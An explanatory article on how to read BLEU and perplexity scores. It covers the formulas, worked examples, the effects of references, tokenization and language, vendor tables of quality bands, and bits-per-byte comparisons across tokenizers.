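# Interpreting BLEU and perplexity: baselines, score differences and the choice of metric for language systems

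## What BLEU and perplexity compute, and what a score needs to be readable alone

BLEU and perplexity are automatic measures of how well computer systems handle language. BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") scores a machine-written text by how many short runs of words it shares with a text that a person wrote for the same purpose. Kishore Papineni and three colleagues introduced it in 2002 as a fast, cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation, and it became the dominant metric in that field. Perplexity scores a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. The better the model predicts text that was not in its training data, the lower its perplexity. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) still call perplexity the standard way to measure a language model apart from any application in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, for both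 large neural models and the simple word-counting models the chapter teaches.

BLEU and perplexity each return a single number. If a translation system scores 31 BLEU or a language model has a perplexity of 12, a reader can't tell whether that is good without further information, because of what the two formulas compute.

### BLEU

A reference is a text that a person has written as a correct output for a given input, such as a professional translation of a news sentence. A token is a unit of text that a program counts, such as a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a word, and a tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. If each word is one token, "the cat" is a 2-gram and "the cat sat" is a 3-gram.

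BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Plain precision is easy to inflate. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat today", an output of "the" repeated seven times has perfect 1-gram precision, because every word in it occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the counts, so each n-gram matches at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the output's 1-gram precision falls to 2/7.

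The metric takes the clipped precisions for n-grams of length 1, 2, 3 and 4 and combines them in a geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. (Other maximum lengths are possible, but Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, notes that practically everyone stops at four.) Precision alone would favour outputs that leave most of the content out. The fragment "on the mat today" matches the reference in every one of its n-grams. To counter this, the formula multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the output length c and the reference length r:

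$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

For the fragment, c is 4 and r is 7, so the score of 1 is multiplied by a penalty of about 0.47. Most papers multiply scores by 100 and would report this one as 47.2. An output longer than the reference gets no separate penalty, but its extra words lower the precisions.

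Suppose two systems translate the source sentence for that reference. One outputs "the cat sat on the hat today", which is fluent but wrong. The other outputs "a cat was sitting on the mat today", which most readers would accept as a fair paraphrase.

| | "the cat sat on the hat today" | "a cat was sitting on the mat today" |
|---|---|---|
| 1-gram precision | 6/7 | 5/8 |
| 2-gram precision | 4/6 | 3/7 |
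| 3-gram precision | 3/5 | 2/6 |
| 4-gram precision | 2/4 | 1/5 |
| Product | 0.1714 | 0.0179 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 64.3 | 36.6 |

The mistranslation scores almost 28 points higher than the paraphrase. Its one wrong word is near the end and breaks only the n-grams that contain it, so everything up to "on the" still matches. The paraphrase replaces "the" with "a" and "sat" with "was sitting", which changes the meaning little but breaks every longer n-gram in the first half of the sentence. Only "cat" and "on the mat today" still match. The formula gives "hat" for "mat" the same weight as any other mismatch. Iyyer (2023) lists this equal treatment of all words among BLEU's drawbacks in his lecture slides, *Evaluating text generation*.

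BLEU's designers meant it for test sets of hundreds or thousands of sentences, so it is unfair to judge it on one. To score a whole set, the program adds up the matched n-grams of each length across all sentences, divides by the total number of n-grams of that length, and takes the geometric mean of these precisions once at the end. If the two outputs above were one system's whole test set, the pooled precisions would be 11/15, 7/13, 5/11 and 3/9, and the score would be 49.5, whereas the average of the two sentence scores is 50.5.

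Pooling also avoids a problem with single-sentence scores. Without "today", the paraphrase has no matching 4-grams. One precision is then zero, which makes the product zero, so an acceptable sentence scores 0 unless the software adds a small correction, called smoothing. Post observes that zero counts are rare over a large test set. Acceptable paraphrases that score badly may also affect all the systems under test about equally, so that their effects cancel out when the systems are compared, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

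### Perplexity

Perplexity is computed on held-out text, which is ordinary text that the developers kept out of the training data, and it needs no reference output. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) compares a model tested on its training text to a student who gets the final exam a few weeks early. A high mark would then give the instructor no reason to conclude that the student had learned the material. A model powerful enough to have memorised the test text could approach a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

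At each position in the held-out text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it works with. The tester uses only the probability of the token that came next. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of that token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the NLL of the text is the sum of the NLLs of its tokens.

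Dividing by the number of tokens N gives the average NLL per token, which researchers also call the cross-entropy (strictly, an estimate of it from a sample of text). Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})\right)$$

Jurafsky and Martin write the same quantity as the Nth root of one over the probability of the text. Both forms correct for length. Raw probability is unsuitable as a score because it shrinks with every added token, however good the model is.

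For example, if a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their NLLs with base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. These sum to 8 bits, or 2 bits per token, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. The other form gives the same result, since the product of the probabilities is 1/256 and the fourth root of 256 is 4.

A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options at every step has a perplexity of 4. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* gives a similar example, in which a model that considers 100 words equally likely has a perplexity of 100. But perplexity is a kind of average, not a count of the tokens that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. A model that gives red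 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89, although three words are still possible at every step.

Because perplexity is computed from an average of logarithms, a single bad prediction can raise it a lot. If the last of the four tokens above had a probability of 1/1024 instead of 1/4, the total would rise from 8 bits to 16 and the perplexity from 4 to 16. A probability of zero for any token makes the perplexity infinite.

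### Signs and logarithms

Papers report this result under several names, with different signs and logarithm bases. Negative log perplexity equals the average log-probability per token. It is negative, or zero for a perfect model, and higher values (closer to zero) are better. For the four-token text it is −1.386 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Four-token text | Base 2 (bits) | Natural logarithm (nats) | Better direction |
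|---|---|---|---|
| Total NLL | 8 | 5.545 | lower |
| Average NLL per token (cross-entropy) | 2 | 1.386 | lower |
| Negative log perplexity | −2 | −1.386 | higher |
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 | lower |

Perplexity is the same in either base, as long as the logarithm and the exponential use the same one. The values in the other rows change with the base, so a reader who doesn't know the base will misinterpret them. *Switch Transformers* (2021), which introduced a family of very large Google models, reports negative log perplexity in nats and gives −1.731 for T5-Base, an earlier model used as a baseline. That is a perplexity of about 5.65, but a reader who assumed bits would calculate 3.32.

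Readers can also misread a score when its sign is unclear. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) reports "log-perplexity" as positive numbers, where lower is better, with a baseline of 1.677 on a task of filling in deleted stretches of text. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), which uses a similar task, also reports its losses as positive numbers, but says that two model variants reached "significantly lower negative log perplexity" than the baseline. Taken literally, this means the variants did worse, and the change of training method described next suggests that the literal reading is correct. A reader who takes "negative log perplexity" as another name for loss will conclude that the variants did better.

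The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* recommends reporting cross-entropy in bits, which would at least standardize the logarithm base. Common machine-learning software computes it in nats, so both units remain in use. The safest way to compare two cross-entropy figures is to convert both to perplexity.

### Five conditions for reading a score alone

Even a score as simple as accuracy on a multiple-choice test means little without a baseline. If each question has four options, blind guessing gives 25% on average, so 40% looks modest. A candidate who knew a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would average 40%.

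A reader can interpret a score on its own only if it has five properties: a known floor, such as the guessing rate; a known and reachable ceiling; equal differences that mean the same thing anywhere on the scale; stability across test sets and software; and a known relationship to quality. Readers usually rely on these properties without noticing.

The floor is the score of a method that does nothing useful, which need not be the worst possible score, as the 25% shows. The lowest possible BLEU score is zero, but a worthless translation may score above that on a given test set. Perplexity, for which lower is better, has no upper limit. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests a more helpful baseline, the perplexity of a model that gives every token the same probability. This equals the size of the vocabulary, and any useful model must beat it. But beating it shows very little,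 because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model with a perplexity of 49,000 does so.

The ceiling is the best score attainable on a test. A well-prepared candidate can get 100% on a multiple-choice test if the answer key is right. A translator would have to reproduce a single reference word for word to get 100 BLEU against it, and Iyyer points out that human translators score low too. A model would have to predict every token of an unseen text with certainty to get a perplexity of 1. The lowest attainable perplexity is that of the best possible model of the source, but nobody knows exactly what that value is for natural language. As The Gradient explains, cross-entropy is the sum of the text's own unpredictability and the model's error. A reader who sees a cross-entropy of 7 can't tell how much of it a better model could remove.

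A score can show how much better one result is than another only if equal steps in the score mean the same thing. A multiple-choice test meets this condition only roughly, because each point represents the same number of questions but some questions are harder. For BLEU, the meaning of a step depends on which systems are being compared. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) reports that a gain of 2 BLEU agrees with human judges about 90% of the time when one system is a modified version of the other, and about 55% of the time, close to chance, when the systems are unrelated.

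Differences in perplexity have an exact statistical meaning on a logarithmic scale. A drop from 40 to 20 and a drop from 20 to 10 are both gains of one bit per token, although the first is 20 points and the second is 10. The gain in bits doesn't show how much a user benefits. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), a study of language models in 252 languages, acknowledges that a change of 1.0 in log-likelihood has no concrete practical implications. It restates its scores as the amount of training text in the language that would have produced the same result.

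A system's score is stable if it stays the same whichever program computes it, and roughly the same on another test of the same kind. A multiple-choice exam meets the first condition, because any two people with the same answer key will mark it identically. BLEU depends on how the software tokenizes the reference and on the number of references. Perplexity values are comparable only with the same tokenizer and test set, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) explains.

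The last condition is validity, which means that the score has to track the quality people care about. The evidence for perplexity is mixed. Jurafsky and Martin write that better perplexity usually goes with better results on a practical task but does not guarantee them. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* measured this link across many variants of one model and found rank correlations (where 1 is perfect agreement in order) of 0.87 with a set of language-understanding tests, 0.80 with summarisation and 0.69 with question answering.

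*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which builds on 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that models with equal pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size and architecture, as long as their training data is the same. This would make perplexity useful for research, but it helps less with interpreting a single score, because we could infer that two such models are alike but not what either can do.

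### The argument in premises

The case for never reading these scores alone is short enough to write out.

1. A score that fails some of the five conditions needs a comparison before anyone can interpret it.
2. BLEU and perplexity each fail several of the five.
3. So a BLEU score or a perplexity needs a comparison before anyone can interpret it.

The examples above make the second premise plausible but don't prove it. A proof has to treat each metric separately, because BLEU and perplexity fail for different reasons. The first premise is conceptual, and an obvious objection to it is that people read BLEU scores alone all the time. *Leveraging Sentence-oriented Augmentation and Transformer-Based Architecture for Vietnamese-Bahnaric Translation* (2026) reproduces a table for reading scores this way. In the table, a score below 0.10 means the translation is "almost useless", 0.10 to 0.19 means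 the gist is hard to get, and 0.20 to 0.29 means the gist is clear but the grammar has substantial errors. Just before the table, the paper strongly advises against comparing BLEU scores across different corpora and languages.

The warning against comparing scores across corpora seems to conflict with the table of verbal grades, because the table applies the same bands to every test set. If the warning is right, the table can mislead on any test set that differs from the ones it was based on.

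A researcher who has worked on one test set for years can tell at a glance whether a BLEU score is respectable, but only by comparing it with remembered scores from dozens of other systems on the same sentences. A newcomer who doesn't know those scores cannot interpret the number.

Even a crude comparison makes a perplexity score much easier to interpret. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million more. A model that uses the two preceding words had a perplexity of 109, a figure that means almost nothing on its own. A model that uses one preceding word had 170, and a model that uses only the frequency of each word had 962. The comparison shows that the first word of context accounts for most of the reduction in perplexity and that the second reduces it further.

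Comparison is necessary for interpreting a score, but it is not sufficient. Another system's score can substitute for a missing floor, and a human translator's score for a missing ceiling, but neither shows that the metric tracks quality. If a metric ranks "hat" above a fair paraphrase, the difference between two systems' scores is well defined but doesn't reliably measure quality. The scores must then be compared with evidence outside the metric, such as human ratings or results on the task itself. This is why Jurafsky and Martin advise confirming an improvement in perplexity, where possible, by running the model in a real application.

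## Why a BLEU score cannot be read alone

BLEU fails the first four of the five conditions for reading a score alone. It has no clear floor or reachable ceiling, its steps are uneven, and its scores change with the test set and the software. The ceiling is the easiest to check because researchers have scored human translations with BLEU since the metric appeared.

### What human translators score

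The paper that introduced BLEU (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) compares two human translators with three commercial systems on about 500 sentences of Chinese news translated into English. Against two professional reference translations, the better human translator, a native English speaker, scored 25.7 out of 100. The other, a native speaker of neither language, scored 19.3. The systems scored 9.3, 8.3 and 5.3.

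A good translator scores only about 25 out of 100 because most sentences have many correct translations. *What is a Better Translation* (Koehn, 2011) shows ten people's translations of the same short Chinese sentence, and no two are the same. BLEU magnifies small differences because it also counts matches of longer n-grams. Suppose each word of a translation has a 70% chance of matching the reference, independently of its neighbours. The 4-gram precision is then 0.7⁴, or 24%, and the BLEU score is 41. Under the same assumption, a score of 25.7 means that about 58% of the words match. The model is rough because real matches come in clusters, but it shows how two translators can agree on most of their words and still score far below 100.

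Scores also vary widely between sentences. *Evaluating the Output of Machine Translation Systems* (Lavie, 2010) gives sentence-level scores for human reference translations from 2003, with a mean of 37.3 and a standard deviation of 21.4.

A human translator's BLEU score is not a practical ceiling, because machines can reach it without translating as well as people do. Koehn reports that human translations scored barely higher than machine translations, if at all, even though the human ones were better. A system gains points whenever its wording moves closer to the reference, even if the old wording was just as good. The human score is useful only as a comparison on the test set where it was measured.

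### How references change the score

When a test set has several references, an n-gram in the output counts as a match if any of them contains it, so another reference can add matches but can't remove any. The brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the output.

The paraphrase "a cat was sitting on the mat today" scored 36.6 against the single reference "the cat sat on the mat today". Adding a second translator's version, "a cat was lying on the mat", as a reference raises the first three n-gram precisions to 7/8, 5/7 and 3/6, and the score to 50.0. The mistranslation with "hat" gains no matches and stays at 64.3. Although neither output changed, the extra reference cut the mistranslation's lead from almost 28 points to about 14.

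The effect is large on real test sets too. The native English speaker in the 2002 experiment scored 25.7 with two references and 34.7 with four, so Papineni and colleagues warned against even rough comparisons between tests with different numbers of references. Post gives a more recent example from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which evaluates systems on shared test sets every year. One system's English–Finnish output in 2017 scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

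Post also points to the Arabic–English and Chinese–English test sets from NIST, the US standards institute. These have four references, and systems scored in the high 40s on them and later in the low 50s. People remember these scores as typical of the language pair and forget the four references. A Microsoft manager quoted by the trade publication Slator advises anyone who hears of a very high BLEU score to ask how many references there were.

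Most test sets now have only one reference translation per sentence. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013), in *BLEU Deconstructed*, consider BLEU unreliable with a single reference. The 2002 BLEU paper is more optimistic. In its test, five translators and systems kept the same ranking when they were scored against one of four references, picked at random for each news story. The two positions are compatible because using a single reference can change every score without changing the ranking.

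The style of the references can matter even more than the number of references. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to rewrite the German references of a WMT test set as much as possible without changing the meaning. One source sentence was a headline about the bells of St. Martin's falling silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The standard German reference keeps that order, while one paraphrase begins with the churches' problems and ends with the bells.

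The system that human raters had ranked first scored 43.6 BLEU against the standard references and 15.1 against the paraphrases. Raters scored the paraphrases only slightly lower for adequacy (81.8 out of 100, against 85.3 for the standard references), so most of the 28-point drop must come from wording. Human translators and translation systems both tend to follow the structure of the source sentence, so their translations share long n-grams that a freer translation would not contain.

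### The bottom of the scale and the size of a step

An acceptable sentence can score 0, as the cat paraphrase without "today" does, so zero is not a useful floor. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* uses the reference "The NASA Opportunity rover is battling a massive dust storm on Mars." One candidate translation reads "The Opportunity rover is combating a big sandstorm on Mars." It conveys most of the meaning but scores 0 because it shares no run of four tokens with the reference.

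Nearly every system scores above 0 on a large test set, so the difficulty is deciding which scores are bad. John Tinsley, head of a translation technology company, told Slator that it is probably safe to call a score below 15 very bad. But six of the seven best systems in the test by Freitag and colleagues scored below 15 against the paraphrased references.

A gain of one BLEU point can represent quite different amounts of extra matching text, because BLEU combines n-gram precisions in a geometric mean. The documentation of SacreBLEU, a program that Post released to standardize the metric, shows an output with a score of 20.8 and precisions of 54.4%, 26.6%, 14.9% and 8.7% for 1-grams through 4-grams. If the 4-gram precision rose by five percentage points, the score would rise by 2.5. If the 1-gram precision rose by the same amount, the score would rise by less than 0.5.

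In the 2002 paper, larger BLEU differences also did not always correspond to larger differences in human judgements. Bilingual judges found a small but statistically significant difference between the two best systems, which were one BLEU point apart, but could not reliably distinguish the two human translators, who were more than six points apart. Judges who read only the English did notice a difference between the translators, so the importance of that gap depends partly on whether the reader cares about fluency.

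### Tokenization, letter case and smoothing

BLEU compares tokens, so the score depends on how the program splits the reference and the output into tokens. Post scored one system's WMT 2017 translations with three common tokenization schemes: a widely used tokenizer, the same tokenizer with hyphenated compounds split, and the tokenizer built into WMT's official scoring script. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged about one point over twelve translation directions and reached 1.8 for German into English.

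| Scoring method | German to English | English to Czech | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tokenizer | 31.2 | 20.7 | 33.3 |
| Common tokenizer, compounds split | 31.7 | 20.7 | 33.3 |
| WMT tokenizer | 33.0 | 20.1 | 32.0 |
| WMT tokenizer, letter case ignored | 34.2 | 20.6 | 32.8 |

The WMT tokenizer raises the German–English score and lowers the other two, so a reader can't correct for a different tokenizer by adding or subtracting a constant. Ignoring letter case never lowers the score in these results, and it adds about a point for translation into English. Together the two choices raise the German–English score by 3.0 points, from 31.2 to 34.2.

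Mistakes in handling the references can distort a score as much. Many older systems replaced rare words with a single "unknown" token, and a researcher could easily apply that step to the references by accident. When Post simulated this error, the English–Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. Differences between programs can be at least as large. Seven implementations of BLEU gave the same machine-written code comments scores between 21.2 and 24.8.

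Smoothing, the correction for zero counts, matters mostly for short texts, and its size is arbitrary. The Mars translation that scored 0 has eight 4-grams, none of which match. One of SacreBLEU's methods counts this as a tenth of a match, which gives a score of 14.1. The default method counts it as half a match and gives 21.0. A third method adds 1 to both the matches and the totals for all n-grams longer than one word, and gives 27.0.

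These differences disappear when the counts are pooled over a large test set, but they remain when sentence scores are averaged. Google's second candidate for the same reference, "A NASA rover is fighting a massive storm on Mars.", scores 27.2. If the two candidates made up a system's output for a two-sentence test set, the average sentence score would be 13.6 without smoothing and 24.1 with the default method. The pooled score would be 22.0 either way, because one matching 4-gram is enough to keep the pooled 4-gram precision above zero.

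Pooling can work with only 25 sentences. When Papineni and colleagues split their test set into blocks of that size and averaged the block scores, the native English speaker's translations scored 25.6, compared with 25.7 for the whole set.

Readers often can't find out which settings a paper used. Post looked for them in seven well-cited papers and could not determine the exact settings in four. One of the four was the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. It was unclear whether that paper's score ignored letter case.

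### What a SacreBLEU signature settles

Post's remedy was to have the scoring program, SacreBLEU, handle tokenization instead of researchers. It takes untokenized text, applies its own tokenizer to the output and the reference, and downloads standard test sets. With each score it prints a short signature for authors to include in their papers. The signature for the score of 20.8 above, for example, records that the test used one reference, preserved letter case, applied the WMT tokenizer (called 13a) and smoothed zero counts with the default method. It also records a setting for very short texts and the program's version. If two papers report the same signature for the same test set, most of the software differences described above can't explain a gap between their scores.

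The signature doesn't show whether the settings suit the language. Japanese is written without spaces between words, so the default tokenizer, 13a, splits it badly. In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, a Japanese output scores 2.1 with 13a and 14.5 with a tokenizer made for Japanese. A reader could spot the mistake from the signature only by knowing what 13a does.

The signature can also leave out the test set. The first version, which Post printed in 2018, included the test set and the language pair. The version 2.0.0 signatures in the documentation include neither, so authors have to state them separately and precisely. The popular WMT 2014 English–German test set, for example, has two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004. Users can also supply their own references, and a signature that lists one reference is the same whether that reference is a literal translation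 or a free paraphrase. In the German test above, this difference changed the score by 28 points.

### Language and subject matter

Even when the same software computes them, BLEU scores depend heavily on the target language. In *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020) trained translation systems of the same design on European Parliament proceedings, using only sentences available in all 21 languages of the study. Each system had the same amount of training text, and the test sentences had the same content. Scores for translation from English still ranged from 27.7 for Estonian to 50.2 for Spanish.

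Much of this comes from inflection, the changes in a word's form that mark things like number, case and tense. In Turkish, the single word "evlerimizde" means "in our houses". If a system writes "evimizde" ("in our house") instead, that one small error leaves no matching word. The same error in English still leaves two of three words correct. Languages with many word forms also use fewer words to express the same sentence, so each wrong ending keeps a larger share of the n-grams from matching.

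An alternative explanation is that systems really translate worse into Estonian than into Spanish. To test this, Bugliarello and colleagues measured how much the source sentence helps a model predict the translation. They computed the NLL of each target sentence under a language model that couldn't see the source, and subtracted its NLL under the translation model, which could. They call the difference cross-mutual information. For English to Finnish, the average NLL fell from 158.6 bits per sentence to 60.6, so the cross-mutual information was 98.0 bits.

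| Direction | BLEU | Bits saved per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 50.2 | 108.1 |
| English to French | 45.7 | 99.7 |
| English to Estonian | 27.7 | 100.2 |
| English to Finnish | 30.5 | 98.0 |
| Finnish to English | 38.2 | 92.1 |

French and Estonian are 18 BLEU points apart but almost equal in bits saved. English to Finnish has a lower BLEU score than Finnish to English but saves more bits. These results are good evidence that the BLEU gaps overstate the differences in difficulty. They don't prove that the Estonian output was as good as the French, because bits saved are calculated from the model's probabilities, not from the text it produces.

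Outside such controlled experiments, inflection is one of several causes of the gaps between languages. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* also attributes them to the amount of training data and research attention each language has received. *A Large-Scale Study of Machine Translation in the Turkic Languages* (2021) found that scores for translation from English into a Turkic language were typically about half those in the opposite direction.

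*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) calls BLEU unsuitable for such languages and relies almost entirely on chrF, which compares runs of characters and so gives partial credit to a word with the wrong ending. *Nsanku* (2026), an evaluation of translation for Ghanaian languages, reports both metrics but keeps BLEU mainly for comparison with earlier work.

Subject matter also affects the score, because repetitive text is easy to match. Freitag and colleagues looked at which of the top system's 4-grams most often matched the standard references in the German news test. The most common, with 28 matches, was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. They consider such stock phrases crucial for scores above 40.

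If a legal notice or other boilerplate that the system reproduces perfectly replaced a tenth of the test text in the SacreBLEU example, the score would rise from 20.8 to 30.2. The precisions would rise to 59.0%, 33.9%, 23.4% and 17.8%, even though the system would translate the other nine tenths exactly as well as before.

Overlap between the test text and the training text also raises the score. The head of another translation company told Slator that a test related to the content used to build a system may give an artificially high score. In the forum thread *Bleu score for all the languages for general use-case* (Kumari, 2021), a customer asked Google for the BLEU scores of its translation models in ten languages. Someone replying from a Google address said the company doesn't publish them and explained that a score is only meaningful to someone who knows the data behind it.

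### Tables that assign quality levels to scores

The best argument for reading a BLEU score alone is that companies publish tables for doing so. The verbal grades quoted earlier, which start at "almost useless", match those in Google's table, where the top grade is "often better than human" for scores above 60. *Translation Performance Metrics*, a help page from another vendor, aiXplain, repeats the grades almost word for word.

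Google gives no data or source for the bands, but they probably go back to a slide in Lavie's 2010 tutorial. Both the slide and Google's pages label a colour scale "General interpretability of scale". Lavie puts understandable translations above 30 and good, fluent ones above 50, and both numbers are boundaries in Google's table. He gives no data for them either. On the previous slide, he warns that BLEU scores are not fully comparable across languages, or even across test sets for the same language. The human reference translations in the same tutorial have an average sentence score of 37.3, well below his threshold of 50 for good, fluent translations.

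The scores of human translators, and of the best German system, provide a direct test of the bands.

| Translation | References | BLEU | Google's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, native in neither language (2002) | two | 19.3 | "Hard to get the gist" |
| Human, native English speaker (2002) | two | 25.7 | Clear gist, "significant grammatical errors" |
| The same native speaker | four | 34.7 | "Understandable to good translations" |
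| Top-ranked German system (2019) | one, paraphrased | 15.1 | "Hard to get the gist" |
| The same German output | one, standard | 43.6 | "High quality translations" |

The table's band from 20 to 29 is plainly wrong here, because it attributes significant grammatical errors to a native speaker whose English the judges rated above that of every other translator and system in the test. The translator would probably score lower under Google's settings, because Google's version of BLEU is case-sensitive and Papineni and colleagues ignored case. The same translation also moves up a band when the number of references goes from two to four.

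BLEU measures similarity to a human translation, so a score in the top band shows that the output is closer to the reference than another person's translation would usually be. It can't show that the output is better than the reference. Tinsley's rule of thumb is that a score above 60 probably means there is a mistake in the test.

Google calls the bands in its table a rough guideline, and nobody meant them for paraphrased references or for Chinese news in 2002. They could hold where the language pair, subject matter, tokenizer, and number and style of references stay fixed, and where someone has checked the boundaries against human ratings of similar systems. A company that translates the same kind of manual from English into Spanish every month could draw up such a table. But its boundaries would summarize earlier comparisons on that material, so the company would need new ones for Estonian.

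Google Cloud's *Evaluating models*, a guide for customers who train their own translation models, puts the warning against comparing scores across corpora and languages just above the table. Google's other page on BLEU has the same table without the warning. The tool Google gives these customers is more helpful than either page because it lets them score up to five models on the same new test set and includes Google's standard model by default.

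## Why a perplexity cannot be read alone

Unlike a BLEU score, a perplexity has an exact meaning even without another model's score for comparison. Its logarithm is the average code length per token when the model is used to encode the test text. But this measures only how well the model predicted that particular text with one particular tokenization.

### Log perplexity as a code length

A compression program can use a language model to shorten a text by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones. The ideal code uses one bit for a token with probability 1/2, two bits for 1/4 and three bits for 1/8. The four-token text in the first section therefore takes 8 bits, the same as its total NLL in base 2. A second program with a copy of the model can work out the same probabilities and recover the text exactly. For probabilities that aren't powers of one half, arithmetic coding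 comes within about two bits of the text's total NLL.

The base-2 logarithm of a model's perplexity on a text is the average number of bits per token when the model is used to compress that text. This doesn't count the size of the model itself, which is also needed to decompress the text. Identifying one of k equally likely tokens takes log₂ k bits, so a perplexity of k means the same average uncertainty as a uniform choice among k tokens.

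Compression contests use the same scale, bits per character. The Hutter Prize began in 2006 as a contest to compress a 100-megabyte extract of Wikipedia. The Gradient reports that the leading entry in April 2019 had shrunk the extract by a factor of 6.54, to about 1.22 bits per character.

If one model encodes a text in 8 bits and another needs 10, the first predicted that text better, whatever their designs. But the code length doesn't show how close either model is to the best possible one. A perplexity of 2 is the best any model can do on a long record of fair coin tosses, but on a record that strictly alternates heads and tails, it means the model has missed the whole pattern.

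Perplexity also doesn't directly measure the quality of a model's output, because the model doesn't generate any text during the test. Changing the rule for picking tokens from the model's probabilities can turn sensible output into endless repetition without changing the perplexity.

### Tokens, bytes and characters

Suppose the four-token text is 16 bytes long, and a second model's tokenizer cuts it into 8 tokens. The second model also needs 8 bits in total, so the two models predict the text equally well.

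| Same 16-byte text | Cut into 4 tokens | Cut into 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total NLL | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Average NLL per token | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |
| Bits per byte | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The perplexity halves because the same 8 bits are spread over twice as many tokens. With one token per byte it would be 1.41, and with the whole text as a single token it would be 256. Bits per byte, the total NLL in bits divided by the length in bytes, stays at 0.5 throughout. For a text of N tokens and B bytes, the conversion is

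$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B}\,\log_2(\text{perplexity}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{\,\text{bits per byte}\,\times\, B/N}$$

Converting a published perplexity therefore requires the average number of bytes per token, B/N, on that test text, which varies with the tokenizer and the kind of text. *zip2zip* (2025), which introduces a method for merging tokens while a model runs, measured 4.1 bytes per token on computer code for the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.3 for that of Google's Gemma 3. Two models that used these tokenizers and both needed 0.5 bits per byte on that code would have perplexities of about 4.1 and 3.1. On chat text, the tokenizers average 5.1 and 5.0 bytes per token, so no fixed correction works for both kinds of text.

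Bits per character is calculated like bits per byte, but divides by the number of characters. In plain English text a character is usually one byte, so the two measures are nearly equal. The Gradient describes how to convert bits per character to a per-word measure for a dataset that averages 5.6 characters per word. At 1 bit per character, the perplexity is 2 per character and 2^5.6, or about 49, per word.

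Bits per byte allows some comparisons that would be meaningless in perplexity. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared models that read single bytes, with a vocabulary of 256, and models that read pieces of words, with a vocabulary of 49,152. The byte models had fewer bits per byte at the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the word-piece models had fewer at the same amount of training computation. Wang and colleagues also note that reversible tokenization leaves the total entropy of a text source unchanged, so a new tokenizer can change how well a model predicts the text without changing how predictable the text is.

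Bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokenizer, though many papers say it is. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, using untrained models that give every token the same probability. If the metric were independent of the tokenizer, all such models would score the same. But an untrained model with a vocabulary of V tokens needs log₂ V bits for each token, so its score on a text of N tokens and B bytes is (N/B) log₂ V bits per byte. A larger vocabulary raises the number of bits per token but reduces the number of tokens, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the lowest score comes at a vocabulary of about 24,000.

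An untrained model would need about 3.7 bits per byte of web text with Llama 3's tokenizer (a vocabulary of 128,000 and 4.6 bytes per token) and about 4.0 with Gemma 3's (a vocabulary of 256,000 and 4.5 bytes per token). Both results use the bytes-per-token figures in *zip2zip*.

Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from common sequences in a body of text, so even a model that has learned nothing and gives every token equal probability favours common text and can score below 8 bits per byte. If the tokenizer simply cut text into blocks of equal length, the same model would score exactly 8 bits per byte, whatever the block length.

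Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can avoid the problem without giving up something else. They list three properties that researchers would want:

1. With the tokenizer fixed, only the true probabilities get the best expected score.
2. Two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score.
3. Untrained models tie.

Suppose two untrained systems, A and B, have tokenizers that lead them to different predictions, and the text follows A's probabilities exactly. Another model, C, could use A's tokenizer but make the same predictions as B. A scores better than C by the first property, and C scores the same as B by the second. A therefore scores better than B, which violates the third property.

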